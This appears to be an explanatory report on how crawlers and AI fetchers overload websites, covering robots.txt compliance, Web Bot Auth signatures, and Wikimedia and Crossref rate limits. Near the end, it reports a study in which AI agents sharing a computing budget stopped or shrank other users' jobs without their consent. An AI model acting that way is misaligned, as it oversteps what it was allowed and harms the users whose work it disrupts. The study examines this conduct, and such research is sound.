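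Netgear released corrected software from July 2003, but neither the company nor the university expected many owners to install it. The routers seemed to work, and Netgear couldn't contact most owners because few had registered their routers. The university went back to answering the requests, which made most of the routers send far fewer of them. It also considered adding time servers at three sites in Wisconsin, or giving up as many as 4,096 of its internet addresses so that networks elsewhere would discard the requests.

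Netgear cooperated, and in August 2003 it was working on an agreement with the university. Soon after Plonka identified the cause, the company gave the university $375,000 over three years, according to *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Bursts of about 100,000 requests a second still occurred that August, and Plonka guessed that half the routers might still be in use five years later.

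Another router maker, SMC, made the same mistake as Netgear. About 85,000 of its routers asked an Australian research agency's time server for the time twice a minute whenever they got no reply. *The Rising Tide*, a paper on accidental floods, describes a Windows program called Tardis that overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin in 2002 with about 420 requests a second. Requests fell substantially after the server began to give out the wrong time. The Wisconsin team decided against doing this, partly because other people relied on its server for the right time.

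AI fetchers should be much easier to fix than home routers, because they run on machines the vendor controls. Anthropic's new handling of no-store pages appeared in the researchers' tests between October 15 and 17, without any user installing an update. A vendor could introduce a rule to wait when a server asks in the same way.

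## robots.txt and signed identification for bots

A server can tell a client to wait only after receiving its request. To try to prevent automated requests for pages that put a heavy load on its server, a site can publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages automated clients should leave alone. The file works only if clients read and follow it, and rules for a particular bot work only if that bot gives its real name. Web Bot Auth, a newer system that is still a draft, would let a site check the name.

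### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster created robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it voluntarily and used it for more than 20 years without a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published one in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022).

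A library might publish this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /staff
```

The first group applies to every crawler that has no group of its own. These crawlers should skip all addresses that begin with /search, so a single line covers a billion filtered search pages. They may still read /search/help, because the longest matching rule applies. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should stay off the whole site.

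ExampleBot, an invented crawler, may visit the search pages. It has its own group, so it follows only the rules in that group. An operator who adds a group for one crawler must therefore repeat in it any general rules that the crawler should still follow.

Nothing enforces the rules in robots.txt. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and warn that listing a path in the file makes that path public. A site that wants to keep a folder private needs to protect it with a password.

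### Crawl-delay and error codes

Many sites use a crawl-delay line in robots.txt to request a wait between pages, such as 10 seconds. The line isn't part of the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, which defines only "allow" and "disallow" rules. Crawlers may interpret other lines but don't have to, so one that ignores a crawl-delay still complies with the standard. The standard provides no way to slow a crawler down, although robots.txt was created to prevent overload.

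Crawler operators have some reason to ignore long delays. At one page every 10 seconds, a crawler can read 8,640 pages a day and needs almost four months to read a million. The delay also applies to each crawler separately, so 200 crawlers that all obey it can still send a combined 20 requests a second.

The standard's treatment of errors can also surprise an operator during an overload. If a request for robots.txt returns a status code from 500 to 599, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits, though it may drop that assumption after a long time, such as 30 days. If the code is from 400 to 499, the crawler may visit everything. That range includes 429, "too many requests", so a site that applies its rate limit to robots.txt can give a crawler permission to read the whole site, while a 503 would have stopped it. The simplest solution is to exempt robots.txt from rate limits.

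A rule added to robots.txt during an outage may have no effect until the next day, because crawlers may use a saved copy of the file, which they should normally replace within 24 hours.

### An experiment with four versions of the file

The largest controlled test of whether bots obey robots.txt comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analyzed 3.9 million requests to 36 of their institution's websites, made by 130 bots that gave their names and by many other clients. On one busy site, they used four versions of the file for two weeks each:

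- The original file closed only three minor areas of the site.
- The second asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages.
- The third allowed most bots into only one section.
- The fourth banned most bots from every page.

The last two exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines, at the institution's request. For the delay, the researchers measured the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other rules, they measured the share of requests that went to permitted addresses, which under the full ban meant only robots.txt itself.

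| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All named bots, including other types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The totals fit that conclusion, but they are hard to compare because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the delay rule was introduced, and a client that made a single request counted as fully compliant. A crawler that used a new address for every page would therefore have counted as fully compliant with the delay rule.

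The search engine average of 19 percent under the full ban must include bots without individual results in the paper, because the five with individual results all scored at least 36 percent. The others were probably exempt bots, such as Googlebot, which had permission to read the pages. Without search engines, total compliance would be about 54 percent for the delay, 29 percent for the third file and 32 percent for the fourth. It would still be much higher for the delay, but it would no longer fall from the third file to the fourth.

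Changes in behavior give a better idea of each file's effect. Of the 27 bots in the paper's statistical tests, 12 complied significantly more under the full ban than by default, and 6 did so under the delay. ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Amazonbot obeyed the ban completely. Applebot, whose operator also promises to follow robots.txt, scored 4 percent, and Bytespider, whose operator ByteDance makes no such promise, scored 3 percent.

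The averages also give more weight to bots that send more requests, so they understate the share of bots that obey a ban. Suppose nine bots obey and request only robots.txt, 10 times each, while a tenth ignores the ban and requests 910 pages. The average score is 9 percent, although nine of the ten bots obeyed. The weighting still makes sense for an operator worried about load, because the tenth bot can overload the site by itself.

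In a separate analysis of three other sites, fewer than 40 percent of AI search crawlers and AI assistants read robots.txt at least once every week. The claim in the paper's summary that AI search crawlers "rarely check robots.txt at all" is too strong, because a bot failed this test if it missed one week, and the method seems to count weeks in which it had no reason to visit. AI search crawlers' average compliance across the three experimental files was 64 percent, among the highest of any bot type. Still, a site can't count on AI search crawlers and assistants reading a new rule within a week.

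None of these results cover bots that identify themselves as ordinary browsers, as the crawlers that troubled the UNC library did. The operators of such bots are presumably the least likely to obey robots.txt.

### Requests made for a user

The large AI companies use separate names for separate jobs, so a site can, for example, refuse training crawlers but stay visible in AI search. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, list these among others:

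| Company | Training | Search index | Pages fetched for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to requests that a user starts. OpenAI says in documentation quoted by Chen and colleagues that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each of its requests. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for requests from users. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

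OpenAI's position treats the fetcher like a browser. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt when a reader clicks a link, and asking a program to open the page could be seen as the same act. RFC 9309 gives this some support, because it applies to crawlers and its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, which a program opening a single page doesn't do. But it also describes crawlers as "automated clients", which includes fetchers.

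The argument for Anthropic's policy is that a fetcher differs from a browser in several ways. It passes the page to software instead of showing it to the user, and Chen and colleagues think this arguably makes it subject to robots.txt. The service may then use its copy to answer other people's questions. Software may also decide which pages to open, and one question can lead to dozens of requests. The server has to do the same work for each request, no matter who started it.

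The comparison with a browser is convincing when a user names a page and asks for a summary, but much weaker when an agent chooses 40 pages of a library catalog by itself. A sensible compromise would be for fetchers to follow robots.txt for pages the software selects and to exempt pages the user names.

In the autumn 2026 experiment, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the researchers couldn't attribute any requests for it to xAI. However, the test sites allowed every crawler to visit every page, so the experiment couldn't test whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

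OpenAI may have changed its practice. In early 2025, ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt during the full ban at Duke. The results could also differ because the 2026 test used OpenAI's API, while the Duke requests may have come from people using ChatGPT.

Few startups seem to object to fetchers. On October 7, 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt rules of 569 startups that sell to businesses. Five blocked a fetcher that acts for users, three blocked an AI search crawler and 18 blocked a training crawler. Startups want customers to find them, so libraries and publishers may well set different rules. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers.

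About 5 percent of the files contained a Content-Signal line, in which a site uses a format from Cloudflare to state whether others may use its content for search, AI answers or training. The line covers how content is used after it is downloaded, so it doesn't reduce the number of requests.

### Why a User-Agent proves nothing

All these rules depend on the name in the User-Agent, which is easy to fake. Many download programs let users replace it with any text, including "Googlebot".

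Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by comparing the name each bot gave with the network its requests came from. More than 99 percent of the requests under Googlebot's name came from one Google network, so the researchers treated the rest as suspicious. They found suspicious requests for 18 bots, but the numbers were small, such as 33 out of 9,103 for Googlebot. Duke's filters had probably removed many impostors before the researchers saw the traffic.

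The name a bot gives can be ambiguous even when it is honest. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent using the Chromium browser may need to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display correctly, but its operator also wants sites to recognize the agent.

IP addresses are harder to falsify, but an agent's maker often rents machines from a cloud provider, so the address officially belongs to the provider. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. A password for each site would work for a few partners, but a crawler can't arrange one with every site on the web.

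### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures, which let anyone check a message without being able to forge one. Suppose the operator of crawler.example wants to visit a library's site:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on crawler.example. The encrypted connection to the directory shows that the key really comes from that domain.
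3. Before each request, the crawler assembles a short text with the library's domain name, the address of its own key directory, the current time and an expiry time. It signs the text with the private key and sends the signature and these details with the request.
4. The library's server downloads the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature against the request.
5. If the signature is valid, the server applies the library's rules for crawler.example, such as a rate limit.

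RSA, one of the signature methods that the draft illustrates, shows how a public key can check what only a private key can produce. In a toy example, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The crawler converts its text into a number, say 4, and calculates the signature as a remainder after division by 33:

**Signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16**

The server raises the signature to the power of 3 and again takes the remainder:

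**Check = 16³ mod 33 = 4**

The result matches the number the server calculates from the text, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the text so that its number was 5, the check would fail. A forger would need the private key, and finding it from the public key requires splitting 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy here, but real keys typically use numbers of about 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to split.

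If the key directory is offline, the server may be unable to tell whether a signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this as a separate outcome from valid or invalid, because otherwise an outage at crawler.example would make its genuine requests look forged.

Checking signatures can create load. When an unfamiliar bot sends a request, the library's server contacts the bot's directory to download its keys, so a flood of requests naming thousands of directories could trigger thousands of downloads. The draft recommends storing keys, limiting the number and size of downloads, and combining simultaneous requests for the same directory. It also calls for back-off with random delays when a directory fails.

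### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for crawler.example signed the request. It doesn't prove that the crawler is harmless, will respect robots.txt or has the library's permission. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests, then move to another domain after the first gets a bad reputation. A signed crawler can overload a server as easily as an unsigned one.

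Signing lets an overloaded site count all of an operator's requests together, whichever IP addresses they come from. A limit of one request a second for each address would let a crawler with 5,000 addresses send 5,000 requests a second. If the crawler signed its requests, the site could hold it to one a second in total. But an operator trying to avoid limits has no reason to sign, so signing does little against crawlers that use residential proxies.

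Signatures are probably more useful for letting welcome bots in. A repository's filter could recognize an aggregator such as CORE from its signature, even if it had just moved to a new cloud provider. That would help prevent mistaken blocks like those that research repositories reported.

An attacker can still impersonate an honest operator's crawler in some cases. The minimum signature covers the site's domain but not the page, so anyone who obtained a copy of a request could reuse its signature for other pages on the site until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and lets crawlers include the page's path in the signed text. The draft provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies.

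### The state of the standard

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Cloudflare alone produced the first draft, Meunier's (2025) *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, in April 2025. According to the group history in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the IETF approved a working group on October 23, 2025, and expected to send a specification for final review by the end of April 2026. The specification, by Meunier and Sandor Major of Google, did not become a working-group draft until September 1, 2026. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it.

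Software for using the system already exists. The draft lists 11 client programs and three for servers, including an add-on for the widely used Apache web server. Six of the 14 are in Cloudflare's collection. The list doesn't show how much traffic is signed, but according to the draft, most web requests aren't, and sites shouldn't draw conclusions from a missing signature because it doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a bot.

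A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which a bot's operator can state its identity, purpose and expected request rate. This file could be more useful for preventing overload than the signature alone, since a site could compare the stated rate with the bot's actual rate.

### Objections to signed identification

Critics worry that signatures will give more power to the large networks that check them. The design is fairly open, because operators publish keys on their own domains and any site can use them to verify signatures without asking a central authority. But a small library is likely to leave the checking to a company like Cloudflare, which can then decide which signed bots reach thousands of sites. The working group isn't allowed to define a way to track bots' reputations, so companies will probably keep private lists instead.

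The IETF group's *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients. The approved charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, is milder and calls for the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the openness of the web.

Signing also reduces anonymity, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. A large company can sign the requests of millions of users with one key, so the signature reveals little about any one of them. But if a journalist runs a personal agent and signs its requests with a key on her own domain, every site she researches can recognize her. The draft recommends keys that represent a company or a bot instead of a person, but that doesn't help someone whose bot has only one user.

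The draft makes signing voluntary and suggests that bots that don't want to identify themselves shouldn't use the system. This works only while sites accept unsigned requests. If most sites begin to refuse them, people who want to automate their reading anonymously will have few options, and the protocol doesn't cover anonymous authentication.

New and small crawlers face a similar problem, because a valid signature from an unknown domain doesn't give a site any reason to trust them. To sign requests, an operator needs only a domain, a key and some free software, which cost less than IP addresses. But if sites admit only the crawlers they know, they will block a new search engine while admitting Googlebot.

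A low rate limit would be fairer to unfamiliar signed crawlers than a ban. A server that can handle 10 requests a second might allow each of these crawlers one request every 10 seconds. Twenty of them would then use a fifth of its capacity. The site would also need a combined limit for all unfamiliar crawlers, because one operator could otherwise register 100 domains and use the whole capacity.

### Advice for crawler operators

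An IETF draft on best practices for crawlers recommends that crawlers identify themselves in the User-Agent header, according to Chen and colleagues. A crawler can still give a false name, but a truthful one helps a site tell a careless crawler from an unknown attacker.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks crawler operators to follow robots.txt, including any requested crawling rate, and to state their name, purpose and contact details in the User-Agent. It also asks them to give sites a way to request a slower rate or report a problem. The contact details may be the most useful part. UNC's librarians spent months adjusting filters against crawlers whose operators they couldn't identify, and a single email might have been enough if they had known whom to contact.

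EFF knows that many operators won't follow this advice, so it also suggests that sites use caches, serve ready-made files instead of building pages from a database, and slow down particular bots. Ready-made files can remove most of the work a server does on a cache miss, though a catalog can't prepare a billion search pages in advance. EFF warns that puzzles and proof-of-work tests can harm privacy and make sites harder to use.

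EFF considers scraping acceptable when it does no damage, and doesn't want sites to stop it altogether. Search engines, archives and researchers depend on automated access. EFF suggests shared data providers could supply AI companies, so that each company doesn't have to download every site separately. Wikimedia's experience suggests this would help only if the companies used the shared copies.

### Paying for each fetch

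Pay-per-crawl systems let a site charge an automated client for each page it requests. Unlike robots.txt, the charge gives the client's operator a reason to avoid downloading the same page twice. The site must know whom to bill, so it needs a reliable form of identification, such as a signature, rather than a User-Agent header.

Charging per fetch reflects the cost of running a server but not the value of the content. Chen and colleagues point out that a publisher can't tell how many answers an AI service bases on one fetch. At 1 cent per fetch, answering the earlier example's 1,000 questions about one page in a day would cost Anthropic 1 cent and OpenAI at most 48 cents.

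These differences are reasonable for a library that only wants to cover its computing costs, because a service that fetches a page less often also causes less work. A news publisher that expects to be paid for its readers would need to charge per answer, and only the AI company knows how many answers it gave.

Neither kind of price works on a client disguised as a human reader. xAI's fetcher, for example, would have received the pages free unless the site charged human readers too.

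## Wikimedia and Crossref limits on requests to public APIs

A server can enforce a rate limit by refusing requests above a set number, even from clients that ignore robots.txt. That number is hard to choose for a public API, because a limit low enough to stop a careless scraper may also stop a volunteer's bot or a researcher's script. In 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation introduced limits that depend on how well it can identify the client. Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records of scholarly publications, tightened similar limits.

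### The token bucket

A common way to limit a client's rate is the token bucket. The server keeps a supply of tokens for each client, up to a maximum of *b*, and adds *r* tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and when a client has none left, the server refuses its requests until more arrive. In *t* seconds, a client can therefore send at most:

**Requests = b + r × t**

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 5, a client that has been idle can send 10 requests at once and then 5 a second, or 10 + 5 × 60 = 310 in the first minute. Momentum's API documentation, *Rate Limiting*, describes such a bucket for each caller.

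A simpler method counts the requests in each clock minute and resets the count to zero when the next minute starts. With a limit of 300 a minute, a client could send 300 requests in the last second of one minute and 300 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket would allow at most 20 in those two seconds.

### Wikimedia's limits

Wikimedia's APIs let programs search articles, fetch text and data, and make edits. At the end of 2025, about 33 percent of API requests came from automated clients that hadn't identified themselves. On March 2, 2026, Jonathan Tweed of the Wikimedia Foundation announced limits meant to reduce that share. His message is copied in *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) on Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work. The limits cover all of Wikimedia's projects together, so a client can't get a new allowance by switching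 wikis.

Wikimedia already limited requests from each IP address. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic* on the new system's architecture notes that scrapers with many addresses can avoid these limits, and that strict limits block people who share an address. The new limits therefore count requests by client where possible. Requests that the cache can answer don't count.

MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed these limits in late March:

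| Type of client | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| Gives no identification except its IP address | 500 |
| Names itself properly in the User-Agent but doesn't log in | "Low" |
| Browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| Browser, logged in | "Medium" |
| Bot that logs in | 10,000 |
| Community-approved bots, well-known clients and tools on Wikimedia's own cloud | "Very high" |

The limits for anonymous clients took effect on March 12. The Foundation planned to add limits for identified clients in early April, then postponed this to the last week of April. By then it had also changed the limit for logged-out browsers to 200 requests a minute, a figure quoted in *Wikipedia returning 429 for some images* (Arias Mallo, 2026). This allows 12,000 requests an hour, 12 times the March limit. It also means that readers who reach the limit have a shorter wait.

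A bot that logs in is allowed 20 times as many requests as an unidentified one. In January, automated tests for Pywikibot, a toolkit for writing Wikimedia bots, hit a rate limit. Staff replied on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026) that a User-Agent that followed the policy should already be enough to get a higher limit.

Wikimedia's earlier rules had suggested that bots stay logged out, because the cache could then serve more of their requests. Tweed expected no significant harm from reversing this advice and said the Foundation would work on caching for logged-in clients.

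### Whose requests to count together

A name in the User-Agent doesn't always show who is sending the requests. OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, gives its authors' contact details, so all its users would share one allowance. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *rest gateway*, Foundation engineer Daniel Kinzler proposed counting such requests by IP address, which would also stop clients from inventing names to get new allowances. A colleague objected that this would give "a bot from Oracle 1000x the limits you grant to a researcher", because a company can have many addresses and a researcher only one. Kinzler withdrew the proposal.

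OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* describes another way around the limits. The service that matches OpenRefine users' data to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, had been running on a private server. Its operators redirected requests to a copy on Wikimedia's cloud, which is exempt from the limits. This kept the service working but did not reduce its requests.

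### Volunteers' complaints

Volunteers objected within hours of the announcement. On the developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026), Sohom Datta asked for exact numbers because he couldn't tell from words like "low" and "medium" whether he needed to spend the next week rewriting his bots. He also complained that OAuth 2.0, the login method the Foundation preferred, was a heavy burden for hobby projects, and that nobody had shown that volunteers' bots were causing the trouble. Staff seemed to agree with the last point. According to notes from the Foundation's May 2025 event, volunteers "are not the problem".

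The Foundation replied that older login methods would still work if the bot also sent cookies, and it published numbers ten days later. It had a weaker answer to the objection that getting a bot approved, which exempts it from the limits, can take a month of discussion on some wikis. It suggested that most bots wouldn't need approval, because the limits for logged-in clients were generous, and that operators of very busy bots could ask for an exemption as a "known client".

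Datta objected most strongly to the announcement's recommendation of Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service, for heavy use. He thought no volunteer should have to pay for data that volunteers had created. The Foundation answered that it had meant the advice mainly for commercial users and that volunteers could request free access. In June, it raised the free allowance for one Enterprise API from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). A logged-in bot can make 50,000 requests to the ordinary API in five hours, so the free Enterprise service can't replace the ordinary API for a busy volunteer.

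Some complaints came from people whose tools had stopped working. Piotr Gackowski, who said he had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported that two tools for describing images on Commons had become unusable. His edits would average about 140 an hour around the clock, but his request rate could at times have been higher, because editors work in bursts and a tool may send several requests for each edit. Kinzler (2026) answered that the Foundation didn't want to break such tools but couldn't distinguish them from commercial scrapers. The tools would work again if their users logged in or if the tools ran on Wikimedia's cloud.

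Scrapers can create accounts, so a login alone doesn't rule out scraping. Wikimedia Phabricator's *API rate limits* includes an estimate that a limit of 5,000 requests an hour would affect fewer than 0.1 percent of logged-in users, or about 20 people in a given hour. These users are often among the most active editors, so Kinzler suggested higher limits for accounts at least seven days old with 1,000 edits.

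One commenter called 1,000 edits far too many, since few scrapers would make even 50 when they could simply change IP addresses. Kinzler replied that making edits once takes less effort than constantly changing addresses, and that a scraper could make a single edit on each of many wikis without attracting attention. He added that volunteers check one another's edits, whereas engineers notice excessive API use only when something goes wrong. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice depends on how many new users the lower limit would stop. Kinzler guessed fewer than 0.01 percent, and the team planned to measure the share.

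### Faults that the limits exposed

The limits also broke one of Wikimedia's own projects. Abstract Wikipedia builds articles from separate statements, and its pages made one API request for each. A page with over 100 statements could use up a logged-out reader's 1,000 requests in about ten visits. The reader would then lose access to API features on every other wiki, including the tool for asking for help, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Abstract Wikipedia is not compatible with new API rate limits* (2026). Engineers gave the project its own limit and made its software wait longer between retries.

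Another fault affected logged-in editors whose scripts on one wiki requested data from another. The system that enforced the limits couldn't read their login token, so it treated them as anonymous. After a repair, the scripts' initial login checks still counted as anonymous requests. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Authenticated cross-origin requests are being throttled as if unauthenticated (centralauth)* (2026) explains that one busy editor could therefore use up the allowance of everyone at the same IP address without being blocked.

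Much of this traffic came from a single script that marks locked accounts. It made a separate check for every user named on a page, when one check per page was enough. A volunteer corrected it, which removed about 90 percent of the problem requests. Nobody had noticed the waste until the limit inconvenienced people who weren't responsible for it. On Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers discussed a manually maintained list of higher limits for campuses and internet providers where many people share an IP address.

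It is unclear whether the scheme has reduced the load on Wikimedia's servers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic* on enforcing the limits sets a goal of fewer unidentified requests but gives no figure for the outcome. Even a large drop wouldn't prove that the load had fallen, because some scrapers might log in and continue, and others might download ordinary web pages, which staff said in 2025 most companies were already doing.

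### Crossref's public and polite pools

Crossref's API supplies information about papers and other research, such as titles, authors and references. Each item has a DOI, a permanent identifier that libraries and publishers use to find it. The API receives about a billion requests a month, an average of nearly 390 a second.

Crossref had kept the same rate limits since 2013. Its *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* (2025) reports that requests had tripled in five years and that records had grown from 120 million to around 180 million. At times, Crossref couldn't keep the API available to everyone. Crossref didn't blame AI for the growth, so the case is better evidence about rate limits than about agents.

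The limits that Crossref introduced on December 1, 2025, depend on the type of request and on whether the client gives an email address. Clients that give one enter the "polite pool":

| Pool | Single records per second | Searches and lists per second | Requests running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The email address lets Crossref contact someone whose program is causing trouble. Crossref expected the new limits to affect about 40 users a week, and only for some of their requests. It wanted to make the load steadier, not to reduce the total, and said these users could all get the same results by spreading their requests over more time.

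The API is the wrong tool for downloading all of Crossref's records. A client fetching single records at ten a second would need about 208 days to fetch 180 million. Crossref publishes a file of all its records once a year, and users can update their copies through the API.

On July 21, 2026, Crossref changed the limits again because a few users were sending large volumes of complex requests from multiple IP addresses. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) presents limits by type of request as a change, although the numbers match those announced for December. The new rule was to count requests by email address, so a client in the polite pool can no longer get a higher limit by spreading its requests over many machines.

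This has the same weakness as Wikimedia's use of contact details. Colleagues who use their organization's general address share one allowance. A user could also invent new addresses, because Crossref doesn't check that they are real, though it may block users who repeatedly give addresses that don't work. The polite pool is easy for honest users to join because it requires no account or signature. That suits an API whose heavy users are mostly careless, but it wouldn't stop a determined scraper.

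### Why a search should cost more than a lookup

When a client looks up one DOI, the database can use an index to go straight to the record. If the client instead searches for all papers on malaria since 2015, sorted by number of citations, the database may have to examine and sort many records before it returns the first page.

Suppose a lookup takes 5 milliseconds of computing and a search takes 500. Crossref's polite limits allow ten lookups and three searches a second, so a client at both limits would use 50 milliseconds of computing each second on lookups and 1,500 on searches, which is 30 times as much. If the limit for searches were also ten a second, they could use 100 times as much as lookups.

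A token bucket can allow for this by deducting more tokens for requests that take more work, but the server may not be able to measure that work until it has finished. Wikimedia's tentative design deducts a small basic amount when a request arrives, then a further amount afterward for the time the server spent on it. This is more accurate than Crossref's two categories, but a client can't determine in advance how many tokens a request will use.

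Crossref's limit on simultaneous requests adds another form of protection. If a client may make *r* requests a second, may have *c* running at once, and each takes *s* seconds, then:

**Highest steady rate = the smaller of r and c / s**

A polite client can send the full three searches a second if each takes half a second, but only one a second if each takes three seconds. The same kind of slowdown contributed to GitHub's August outage, but here it is useful because it reduces the load when Crossref's server is having trouble keeping up.

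### When every client obeys

As with crawl delays, a limit for each client doesn't cap the total. If 200 agents each obey a limit of 5 requests a second, they can together send 1,000 a second. With the token bucket described earlier, they could also send 2,000 requests at the same instant if they had all been idle. At Crossref, 39 polite clients fetching single records at full speed would send as many requests as the API receives on average.

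To prevent overload, the server also needs a limit on total requests from all clients. If it can handle 600 requests a second, it might allow each of the 200 agents 3 a second and raise the allowance as some finish. This protects the server, but an operator with 100 agents gets half the capacity and a researcher with one agent gets 0.5%. Applying a single limit to all of an operator's agents would be fairer, if the server can identify which agents belong to that operator. It would make no difference if the agents worked for 200 different people.

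Agents can also interfere with one another because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and chose where to send their requests, with up to eight jobs possible per group. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent was given a different number, compared with 6.00 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Groups using Gemini also improved with different numbers, but agents using Haiku made the same choice whatever number they received. For Sol and Gemini, the different numbers led identical agents to act differently, much as random delays do in back-off.

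### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people's agents compete for a shared resource. They compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

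The scenarios came from four simulated settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI computing budget too small for all their jobs; in one scenario, they wanted 288 million tokens of text from a budget of 100 million. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to reschedule a routine patient. In the fourth, groups ordered food or booked trips together.

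The table gives results for the model Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could exchange messages:

| Setting and measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging changes: value merged, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked, with facts given in one call | 83% | 71% |
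| Clinic: same measure, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The gap varied by model. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6-terra's teams did almost exactly as well as its coordinator.

Messages between agents helped less than one might expect. In the computing setting, Opus 5's teams did fall from 30 to 7 percent without them. But at the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for every model except GPT-5.6-terra.

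The computing teams often failed by doing too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a run can have a good total score even when individual users are treated badly.

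The study is more relevant to what happens after a server has imposed a limit than to overload itself. The limit can protect the server while the clients waste the capacity they share. The results don't show that separate agents would overload a public API, because the computing budget had a fixed cap and much of the loss there came from work that agents never started or didn't finish.

The simulations also differ from public APIs, where strangers' agents usually can't message one another and no single agent could serve everyone who uses Wikipedia. The researchers built in conflicts between users and used AI to help write every scenario, so the percentages can't predict how often real services will have this trouble. The main scores are fairly reliable within the simulations because software calculated them from the logs. But the counts of interference rely on Claude's judgments of consent,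 which the researchers didn't check against human judgments.

Better instructions closed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. Opus 5's clinic teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when given rules about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. The coordinator apparently didn't receive the same rules, so this doesn't show that teams are inherently better. In the computing setting, adding an agent told to rank jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the coordinator's, but not those of teams of 16.

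A rule built into the platform is more practical for services that can't choose their users' agents. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had usually received another user's request but often hadn't read it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the block.
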